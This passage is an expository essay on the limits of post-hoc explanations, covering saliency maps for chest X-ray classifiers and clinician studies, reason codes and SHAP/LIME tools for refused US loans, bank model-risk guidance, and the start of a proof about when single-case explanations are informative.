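Networks that read chest X-rays have made the same kind of mistake as the hypothetical vial camera that learned to look for fingerprints. In 2020 several research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on an X-ray with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected a flaw in the training data. Many of the research groups had taken all their X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and all their other X-rays from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering on the images, would separate the two sets of X-rays perfectly, so a network could score well without using the lungs at all.

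They trained their own networks on the same kind of data. The positive X-rays came from an online collection of 408 images, most of them cropped from scientific papers, and the negative ones came from a single American hospital. The networks did very well on new images from these two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. (The measure was AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5, so "half" presumably refers to the part above 0.5.) Networks trained on the Spanish images likewise performed worse on images from the first two sources, even though the Spanish images all came from one region.

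A drop like this can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked several. Performance dropped just as much with simpler networks, so complexity was not the cause. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. The researchers therefore tried counting only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the drop remained.

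### Finding the cue

The researchers made heat maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of using one. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the letter marking the patient's left or right side, arrows, the edges of the image or the shoulders. For one X-ray of a COVID-19 patient, the map highlighted only the diaphragm.

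They also trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network alters images and another tries to tell the altered images from real ones. The GAN learned to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of the disease, but it also added and removed letters and changed the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so each altered image worked like a counterfactual explanation. But because the GAN changed many things at once, it was hard to tell how much the letter mattered by itself.

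To find out, the researchers edited X-rays by hand and ran the network again. As a control, they made 1,000 random edits of the same size.

| Edit | Change in the predicted odds of COVID-19 | Random edits with a bigger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Put the letter from a positive X-ray on a negative one | About a million times higher | 4 of 1,000 |
| Put the letter from a negative X-ray on a positive one | About 280 times lower | 0 of 1,000 |
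| Move the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners | About 700 times higher | 4 of 1,000 |

Each row describes one image, so the table shows how large the effect of these cues can be, but not how large it usually is. It is still much better evidence than a red patch on a heat map, because only the edits showed that the letter changed the output. The drop in Spain had shown that something was wrong, and the maps and the GAN had suggested what it might be.

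One heat map would not have been enough to raise the suspicion. Janizek, then a doctoral student at the Allen School of computer science, told the school (2021) that such a system can appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that its problems become clear only over many images. According to the school, several hospitals had installed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, though perhaps only for research.

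Testing a network at another hospital can also fail to reveal a false cue. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative X-rays in both collections, so a network that relied on it would keep some of its accuracy when tested on the other collection. DeGrave and colleagues therefore concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

### Scrambling the network

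A heat map can reveal what a network has learned only if the map depends on that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputing the maps at each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so its map for a bird photograph should look nothing like the trained network's.

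Raw gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test, but it was failed by Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps barely changed however much of the network the researchers scrambled, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the researchers began scrambling layers. But many displays ignore the signs, and in those the outline of the bird was still visible after the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image itself remains visible in the heat map.

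In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as it might for a network that had learned to recognise digits.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the task. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps clearly differed from those for a random network. Its failure in the original test may therefore partly reflect the choice of images. Passing the test is still weak evidence that a map is reliable, since a map can change with the weights and still mislead people about what the network relies on.

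### Planting a false cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built faulty networks on purpose. For one task, estimating bone age from X-rays of children's hands, they added a hospital tag, "MGH", to the training images of children who had not reached puberty, so that the tag revealed the answer. In other versions, the cue was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the cue to other images switched the output to the class paired with it more than 85% of the time, and as sound only if this happened less than 10% of the time.

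They then compared heat maps with a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Raw gradients | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, tagged image: similarity to a map that highlights only the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network, tagged image: similarity to the same map | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
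| Untagged image: similarity between the two networks' maps | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row is encouraging, because an engineer who suspects the tag and looks at images that contain it will see it highlighted. But the map also highlights the tag, only somewhat less, when the network ignores it (second row), so an engineer who treated the highlighting as proof that the network uses the tag could reject a sound network.

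The third row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look at images without it. Guided Backpropagation gives very similar maps for the sound and the faulty network. The other methods' maps differ more, but only someone with both networks can see the difference. No map of an untagged hand can highlight a tag. None of the methods reliably revealed a network's reliance on blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

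The same researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants were warned about possible false cues. Without a warning or an explanation, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4. Heat maps lowered it to 3, the midpoint of the scale. The only group that rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, which measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes.

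The heat maps did have some effect, since people who saw them without a warning rated the faulty classifier 3 and the sound one 4. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure to evaluate explanations and gives more reason to hope that some of them can reveal a cue nobody suspects.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

Planted cues are artificial, so other researchers have asked whether heat maps for real diseases highlight what a radiologist would mark. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, had radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on X-rays. A separate group of radiologists did the same, to show how well experts agree. The researchers tested seven heat map methods against the first set of outlines. They measured overlap as the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside either.

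Grad-CAM generally did best, but on average it overlapped with the reference outlines about a quarter less than the second group of radiologists did. It did worst on small findings and irregular shapes. The network detected tubes and other medical devices very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the map's brightest point was on the device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may be part of the reason, since the X-rays are about 2,000 pixels wide.

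It is tempting to treat this overlap as a measure of faithfulness, but Saporta and colleagues explain why it isn't. Overlap depends on both the network and the heat map method, and either can be at fault:

| | The map reflects what the network used | The map does not reflect it |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses the disease | The map matches the radiologist | A mismatch makes a good network look bad |
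| The network uses a false cue | A mismatch correctly exposes the cue | The map may or may not match |

A mismatch can therefore come from three of the four combinations, and the radiologist's outline can't show which one. In the second row, a faithful map should produce a mismatch.

A match between a heat map and radiologists' markings is also ambiguous. An enlarged heart is always in roughly the same place, so a program that coloured the heart on every X-ray would agree well with radiologists about where enlarged hearts are, without using the network. A heat map could therefore match their markings even if the network was relying on the letter in the corner.

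Developers still use this kind of agreement as reassurance. *PulmoX-Net* describes a network for lung diseases. Clinicians rated its heat maps 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility, and 93% of the maps had at least some highlighting on the lungs or chest. But the clinicians saw only maps for images that the network had classified correctly, so the ratings don't show whether maps for its mistakes look any less plausible.

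### Plausible maps for wrong answers

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) studied classifiers' mistakes in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The networks were a DenseNet-121, the type that DeGrave and colleagues used, and a vision transformer, a newer design. For each finding that a network reported, the researchers measured how concentrated the heat map was on the chest by dividing the chest's share of the highlighting by its share of the image. A score of 1 means that the chest is highlighted as strongly, on average, as the rest of the image.

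With Grad-CAM, the DenseNet's typical score was about 1.6, whether the finding was right or wrong. The next table shows the chance that a correct finding scores higher than a wrong one, so 0.5 means the score is useless for spotting mistakes.

| DenseNet-121 | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the heat map | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Network's confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

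The model's confidence was only a modest guide to which findings were wrong, but it was a better guide than the heat map everywhere. In Hanoi, 57% of the DenseNet's reported findings were wrong. Keeping the more confident half reduced that to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50%.

Combining the two scores didn't help either. Chapagai and colleagues ruled out an improvement of more than 0.011 on the scale in the table, for either network at any site. In Hanoi, combining them made the DenseNet's error detection worse. Once the researchers accounted for confidence, more concentrated maps went with slightly more mistakes at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi. LIME and SHAP showed a similar change between the hospitals.

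The DenseNet's structure helps to explain why its maps add so little. The network divides the image into a grid of 10 by 10 cells and computes a value $M(u,v)$ for each cell, which represents the evidence for a finding there. The score for the finding is the average of these 100 values plus a constant:

$$z = b + \frac{1}{100}\sum_{u,v} M(u,v)$$

Grad-CAM displays the positive values of $M$, so it accurately shows where the score came from in the last step, but it doesn't independently check whether the score is right. A confident false alarm has a high score, so some cells must contribute strongly to it. Those cells are usually in the chest, as they are for a real disease.

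The maps for both networks also passed a scrambling test like the one from 2018, so a method can pass that test and still give no useful warning of a mistake. The study reduced each map to one number, and a radiologist might notice something that the number leaves out. The maps did help with missed findings at Stanford, but only after the researchers recalibrated the error detector with correct answers from that hospital.

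The cut-off from the training hospital was also wrong for Stanford, which was a simpler problem. The DenseNet's sensitivity for oedema, or fluid in the lungs, fell from 42% to less than 1% there, although it still ranked X-rays with oedema well above those without. A heat map shown beside each reported finding could not have revealed this, because the network reported almost no oedema.

### What clinicians do with the maps

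This evidence doesn't show how doctors respond to a heat map. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays and test results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

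The participants first judged two cases without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the participants also saw image-based explanations.

| AI model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.9 points above baseline | 4.4 points above baseline |
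| Biased | 11.3 points below baseline | 9.1 points below baseline |

With the biased model, explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than without AI. Jabbour says the problem is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

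Explanations helped in some more recent experiments. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. This is decent evidence of a small benefit, though the average doesn't show whether the dermatologists rejected more of the AI's mistakes or accepted more of its correct answers.

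The larger gain in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* is less convincing. Three radiologists were right on 96.7% of 912 CT images without heat maps and 99.9% with them, and they read about 25% faster with the maps. But they always read the images without the maps first, so they might have been faster and more accurate the second time anyway.

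*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges a different weakness, which is that all the AI's advice in the experiment was correct. Anything that persuaded people to follow the advice, including a bad explanation, would therefore have made them more accurate.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its 51 studies at low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain was not statistically significant. In another of the eight, 118 people compared types of explanation and found counterfactual images better than LIME for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But those participants weren't clinicians, and greater trust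 is harmful when the model is wrong.

Newer explanations may therefore help readers a little, particularly when they resemble an expert's reasoning. These experiments don't show that such explanations protect readers from a faulty model. Jabbour's experiment is still the most direct test of that.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Supporters of heat maps can accept most of these results and still defend the maps as a way to decide what to test. The COVID-19 study is their best example. Its researchers tested the shoulders because many maps highlighted them, and found that moving the shoulders changed the output. False alarms also matter less when the maps are used this way. If a map wrongly highlights a hospital tag, an engineer can erase the tag, run the network again and see that the output stays the same.

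I find this defence persuasive when engineers use heat maps to develop or audit a network, because they can look at hundreds of maps, edit the images and measure the effect. A radiologist who sees one map beside one patient's result usually can't do any of this, and is more likely to take a plausible map as a sign that the result is right.

Heat maps are also poor at suggesting cues that have no particular location, such as image sharpness. One alternative is to test the data instead of the network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses "shortcut detectives", networks that each detect one kind of cue. If a detective can tell a collection's COVID-19 X-rays from the others better than chance, a diagnostic network trained on that collection could learn to rely on the same cue. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early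 public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

Developers can run such checks before training. AutoQC, the free software in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, screens large collections for problems and suggests which images a person should review. Like TCAV, these checks can find only cues that someone has thought to look for. But sharpness is an easy property to think of, and checking it might have caught the blurred backgrounds that the heat maps missed.

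## Lending: giving reasons for a refused loan

A US lender that refuses a loan application must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. This requirement comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it. The reasons help people notice discrimination, correct errors in their credit records and learn what lenders look for.

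*Comment for 1002.9*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of Regulation B, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, just because it looks odd. If an automatic rule caused the refusal, such as a rule against lending to anyone with a bankruptcy, the lender must name the factor that triggered the rule. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is sufficient. The CFPB thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

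The letter therefore has to show which inputs affected the model's output, but it doesn't have to explain how the model computed it or show that the refusal was justified.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which gave advice on machine-learning models, reminded lenders to validate any method that only approximates the model it explains. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page records that the bureau withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with another on sample forms. Regulation B still requires lenders to give accurate reasons. The bureau has since amended the regulation, with effect from 21 July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns refusal letters. The most important change removes the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its unequal effects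 on different groups.

### One application, two top reasons

A hypothetical lender uses a scorecard, the traditional kind of credit model, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. Applicants need 160 points. One applicant gets 130, and the lender has to work out which factors lost her the most points.

The reasons a lender gives for refusing a loan depend on whom it compares the applicant with. Under Regulation B, the lender may compare her with the average applicant at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average of all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either of these.

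| Factor | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 48 | 8 | 70 | 30 |
| Use of card limits | 30 | 52 | 22 | 50 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 35 | 0 | 42 | 7 |
| Recent applications for credit | 25 | 27 | 2 | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 130 | 162 | 32 | 192 | 62 |

When the refused applicant is compared with people who barely passed, her main problem is that she uses too much of her card limits. When she is compared with all applicants, it is her payment history. People just above the pass mark have often missed payments too, so her own missed payments look ordinary beside theirs. Both reasons are correct and lawful, though they suggest different remedies. She could pay down her cards within months, but a poor payment history takes years to fade.

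The lender then translates each factor into a reason code, a standard phrase such as "balances too high compared with credit limits", and prints the top few reasons in the letter. With only four factors, the two letters would differ mainly in the order of the reasons. With hundreds of features, they could differ much more in which four reasons they print.

Most machine-learning models have no column of points to read off, so lenders use an attribution method instead. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses a version of the Shapley calculation called Baseline Shapley. In a typical procedure, the lender:

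1. chooses one or more accepted applicants as the baseline;
2. computes each feature's Shapley value by starting from an accepted applicant's record and swapping in the refused applicant's values;
3. averages the results if there are several accepted applicants;
4. ranks the features that counted against the applicant and converts the top ones into reason codes.

Step 2 can produce impossible records if the lender swaps in each feature's value separately. For example, a record could have a $5,000 balance, a $10,000 limit and 27% utilisation, when the utilisation should be 50%. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, avoid this by swapping balance, limit and utilisation together.

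How the lender groups features also affects the ranking. Suppose the invented lender replaces "payment history" with three features for payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, and each accounts for 10 of the 30 points that the applicant lost on payment history against the average of all applicants. Card use, at 20 points, becomes the top reason, even though nothing about her or her score has changed. If the lender adds the points for the three features together before ranking, payment history returns to the top.

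A lender that always compares applicants with people who barely passed must still choose which of those people to use. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue debt) and was using 53% of her available revolving credit. When they compared her with a broad sample of people just above the pass mark, the delinquency was the largest factor. They then compared her with people who had also passed but had delinquency histories more like hers. Those people used 27% of their revolving credit on average, and revolving credit use became the largest factor.

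The second comparison matches people on their delinquencies, which removes much of the delinquency from the explanation and could hide the most serious problem in the file. The broader comparison therefore seems the better default for a letter, even though the second may look fairer because the people are more alike. A lender that doesn't use the broader comparison should at least record why.

A principal reason may also add little information about whether the applicant will repay. Sudjianto and Burakov measure how much a factor adds once the rest of the file is known. In their example, people whose files are otherwise the same as the applicant's have a 10% chance of default, and her revolving credit raises this to 20%. The odds of default rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. If her missed payments and recent applications already indicated the same financial trouble, her revolving credit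 would add almost nothing, even if the model took many points off for it. They therefore keep this measure separate from the reasons in the letter, which have to explain the score.

### Testing the commercial tools

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, worked with researchers at Stanford to test whether the tools sold to lenders pick out the right features. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, used credit records from 2009 to 2017 for more than 600,000 Americans who had applied for a credit card. They built two simple models with 44 features each (a logistic regression and a small neural network) and two complex models with 652 features (a larger neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees).

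Five companies' tools and four open-source ones then each named four features behind the refusal of 3,000 applicants. The models counted an applicant as refused if the predicted chance of default was above 10%. Six of the nine tools used SHAP and three used LIME. Nobody knew the true reasons, so Blattner and colleagues compared the tools with each other and with features chosen at random, using two tests:

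- **Similar applicants.** Find another applicant who closely matches the refused one on the four named features. If the model would accept that person, something other than those four features must have mattered.
- **Changed features.** Improve the four features where possible and run the model again. The predicted risk should fall by more than it does after the same kind of change to four random features.

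The next table shows average results. A good tool has low figures in the first two rows and high figures in the last two. The SHAP column covers the four tools that picked the features with the largest scores in the direction of default.

| Result | SHAP | LIME | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar applicants accepted, complex models | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Similar applicants accepted, logistic regression | 9% | 18% | 27% |
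| Accepted after the changes, complex models | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Accepted after the changes, logistic regression | 9% | 16% | 2% |

For the complex models, the features LIME identified were not much better than random ones, and changing them often increased the predicted risk. LIME did better on logistic regression, perhaps because it explains every model with a weighted sum, and logistic regression is already close to one.

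Using SHAP does not guarantee that a lender will give sound reasons for a refusal. The two remaining SHAP tools ranked features by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, so they could name something in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal. For the complex models, 15% to 24% of the similar applicants for these two tools were accepted, compared with 4% for the tools in the table. Two of the three LIME tools also ignored the sign, which may explain some of LIME's poor results.

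A tool could also do well on the similar-applicants test by naming features that merely accompany the ones the model used, because someone who shares four bad features with the applicant probably shares others. The changed-features test is a partial check on this. Blattner and colleagues also changed the feature most closely correlated with each named one. For the complex models, changing the features named by the four better SHAP tools always had a larger effect than changing the correlated ones.

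Even with the better SHAP tools, the complex models would have refused 87% of the rejected applicants again after the changes. Many started far above the 10% limit, and changing four of 652 features has a limited effect on a prediction. The reasons may accurately describe what counted against an applicant without showing how to get the loan.

Blattner and colleagues also asked the companies for that advice, specifically a realistic path to acceptance within a year. For the complex models, the suggested changes were often too small to reverse the decision unless they involved many features or impractical amounts. A person told to reduce card balances might also take out a personal loan to do it, and the new debt would cancel part of the benefit. Regulation B does not require lenders to give such advice.

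The credit bureau hid the names of some features, so nobody could test the last step, in which a lender converts features into reason codes. The study's models were also less polished than those that lenders use.

Knowing which features matter didn't help much in repairing a model either. Some companies identified the features that contributed most to differences between racial groups and recommended dropping a few of them. Doing so improved fairness little and made the predictions significantly worse. Methods that searched automatically for a fairer model, without first explaining the old one, found much better compromises between fairness and accuracy.

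### How often explanations disagree

Blattner and colleagues also counted how many of the four features two tools had in common when they explained the same refusal by the same model. These are the averages:

| Pairs of tools | Logistic regression | Complex models | Complex models, features grouped into 14 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine tools | 1.76 | 0.74 | 1.50 |
| The four better SHAP tools | 2.38 | 1.79 | 2.25 |
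| LIME tools | 1.14 | 0.31 | 1.51 |

Two tools chosen at random would therefore usually agree on at most one of the four reasons each gives for a complex model's refusal. Low agreement matters less when one tool is known to be poor, but even the four better SHAP tools disagreed on more than half of the features.

Grouping related features reduces the disagreement among good tools, but the figures from Blattner and colleagues don't support their claim that it removes most of it. With 14 types of feature, such as credit utilisation or severe delinquency, the better tools still agreed on only 2.25 reasons out of 4. Agreement rose to 3.10 when the researchers used four groups based on the type of loan, but a reason such as "credit card" is not very specific. Still, the features on which the better tools differed were often closely correlated, so an applicant might not notice much difference between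 the letters.

Changing the model affected the reasons more than changing the tool did. XGBoost and the larger neural network predicted default about equally well, yet the reasons that the better SHAP tools produced for the two models overlapped by only 30%. Two models can reach similar predictions through different features, so this mismatch is not necessarily an error. If two banks refuse an applicant on the same credit file, their letters could give mostly different reasons and be equally accurate.

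Similar problems occur in fraud detection. Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, computed SHAP rankings on 30 random samples of card transactions and measured how stable the rankings were on a scale from 0 to 1. XGBoost scored 0.99, but a neural network that reads transactions as a sequence scored 0.50. When they explained that network with two SHAP programs, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.49. A bank that documents only that it uses SHAP has therefore left out much of what an auditor needs to know.

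Tests of faithfulness do not settle these disagreements, because their results can conflict too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. An invented applicant illustrates two of the tests. She has an old default, late payments and high balances, and the model gives her a risk score of 0.9.

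| Reason given | Score if this is her only problem | Score if this problem is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Old default | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Late payments | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A stated reason can be tested by whether it is enough to produce the score by itself, or by how far the score falls without it. The old default does better on the first test because it produces a score of 0.5 alone. The late payments do better on the second, since removing them lowers the score by 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the old default. The results differ because late payments raise the score mostly in combination with high balances.

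Shanklin and colleagues conclude that an auditor must justify the choice of test by the explanation's purpose. They applied this to a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons by their average Baseline Shapley scores, and found that the refusal letter's purposes and the rules governing it support some of the procedure's choices but leave others open. The second test seems more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to fix, since it measures what would happen if the problem went away. Whoever supplies an explanation can also manipulate it, for instance by choosing the version that is hardest to contest.

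### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid much of this trouble by not using opaque models for important decisions. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model everywhere, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. She also denies that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data have meaningful features, such as those in a credit file.

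The usual reply is that complex models predict better. In the FinRegLab study, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.871 and the logistic regression 0.820, so XGBoost was better at ranking defaulters as riskier than people who repaid. A lender with the better ranking could approve more people without having more defaults.

Uddin and Aziz found a similar gap for fraud, with 0.870 for XGBoost and 0.815 for logistic regression. The practical difference was larger. At its best setting, each model caught between 35% and 40% of the frauds, but logistic regression raised about 2.7 false alarms for every fraud it caught, compared with about 0.6 for XGBoost.

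Neither comparison refutes Rudin, because a standard logistic regression isn't the best readable model possible. In the FinRegLab study, it used only the 44 features that an automatic procedure had selected, and nobody spent much time improving it. One company designed a model with 20 features to be easier to interpret. Blattner and colleagues hid which company's model got which result, but the lowest AUROC among the six company models was 0.844, so the 20-feature model was at most 0.027 behind XGBoost. Its design is proprietary, so outsiders can't judge how readable it is.

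Another company compromised by constraining XGBoost so that most features could move the predicted risk in only one direction. With such a constraint, an extra missed payment can never improve someone's score. A reviewer still can't follow the whole calculation but can rule out some absurd reasons in advance.

The evidence favours trying a readable model first and making the lender show how much accuracy it would lose by using one. Such a model would remove doubt about how it used each factor, but it wouldn't settle every dispute about the refusal letter, because the lender would still choose the baseline for comparison. The invented scorecard's top reason changed with the baseline, even though the scorecard is as readable as a credit model can be.

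### What supervisors and courts ask for

Bank supervisors also use explanations to judge whether a bank understands and controls its models. On 17 April 2026 the three main US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes good practice as having independent experts challenge a model and comparing its predictions with later outcomes, which for a credit model means checking which borrowers repaid.

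The guidance allows validators to use "interpretability measures" or compare a model with others when it isn't practical to evaluate the theory behind it. It doesn't specify which measures to use or how to test them, so a bank could present SHAP scores without showing that they are faithful to the model. The FinRegLab study gives examiners good reason to ask how the bank ranked the features and whether another tool gave the same result.

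The examiner would have limited power to insist. According to the Federal Reserve, banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance, although regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional machine learning, such as XGBoost, but excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Banks have to decide for themselves how to control these two kinds of AI.

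The OCC, which regulates national banks, issued the guidance in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bulletin said that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including the kinds the guidance excludes. It also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, which Blattner and colleagues had cited to support the view that developers must be able to defend every relationship in a credit model as intuitive.

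Regulation B applies whatever model a bank uses. A bank that used a language model to refuse loans would be outside the new guidance, but it would still have to give applicants accurate reasons.

Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, will apply its general rules for models (Guideline E-23) to banks and insurers from 1 May 2027. The rules count AI and machine-learning methods as models.

In the European Union, the strongest requirement to explain a decision comes from data protection law, which is separate from the AI Act's right to explanation. On 27 February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the case of the refused €10-a-month phone contract, the Court of Justice ruled on a person's right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to that person's data. A detailed account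 of every step would not be enough, because it would not be concise and easy to understand.

This goes further than a US letter. A letter can satisfy Regulation B by giving "length of residence" as a reason, without telling the applicant whether she has lived at her address too briefly or too long. That reason would hardly show a European applicant how the company used the data. The invented scorecard makes it easy to give the kind of what-if answer the court suggested. If the refused applicant had used her card limits like the average person just above the pass mark, she would have gained 22 points and reached 152, still below the required 160. If her payment history had matched the average of all applicants, she would have reached exactly 160 and got the loan.

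## A proof that single-case explanations can be uninformative

The applicant in the scorecard example can work out what a better payment history would have done for her because the points table covers every case. An explanation of a complex model usually covers only one. In a 2025 paper now titled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther and colleagues prove that such an explanation can be correct and still give no information about how the model treats anyone else. They conclude that current methods are unfit for audits, regulation and high-risk uses unless the developer supplies something more.

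### What counts as information

Suppose an auditor doesn't have the model but knows what kind it is, for instance a decision tree with at most three levels of questions. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all models it might be. The auditor sees the output for one applicant, $x_0$, and crosses out every model that would have given a different output. Then the explanation arrives, and the auditor crosses out every remaining model that would have had a different explanation. If $f$ is the actual model and $\mathcal{E}$ the explanation method, the sets that remain after each step are

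$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g,x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

Günther and colleagues use the word "trivial" for an explanation that only repeats the output, such as "you scored 130 because your score was 130." Such an explanation is perfectly faithful, but it rules out nothing at the second step.

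To be informative, an explanation must leave a less complex set of possible models, so ruling out a few models isn't enough. For example, a decision tree's output is flat almost everywhere, so its slope at a given applicant is nearly always zero. Learning that the slope is zero excludes only the trees that have a step at exactly her values, and the remaining trees can still give almost any output for other applicants.

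To measure this, Günther and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, a standard tool of learning theory that records how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. Pick $n$ inputs at random and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Find the function in the set whose outputs best match the labels, and score the match by multiplying each output by its label and taking the average. The complexity is the average score over all draws and coin tosses:

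$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\; \sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)$$

If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can match every pattern of labels scores 1. A single function scores 0, because it stays the same whatever the coin tosses. A set of two functions, "always 1" and "always −1", scores 0.5 on three inputs. This is the average of a score of 1 in the two patterns out of eight where all three labels agree, and 1/3 in the other six.

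An explanation is informative if

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

### The slope at one point

An invented credit model has a single input, the share of her card limits that an applicant uses. It returns a score between −1 and 1, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below zero. One applicant uses 60% of her limits and scores −0.2. The explanation is the gradient, here −1, which means her score rises by about 0.01 for each percentage point she cuts from her usage.

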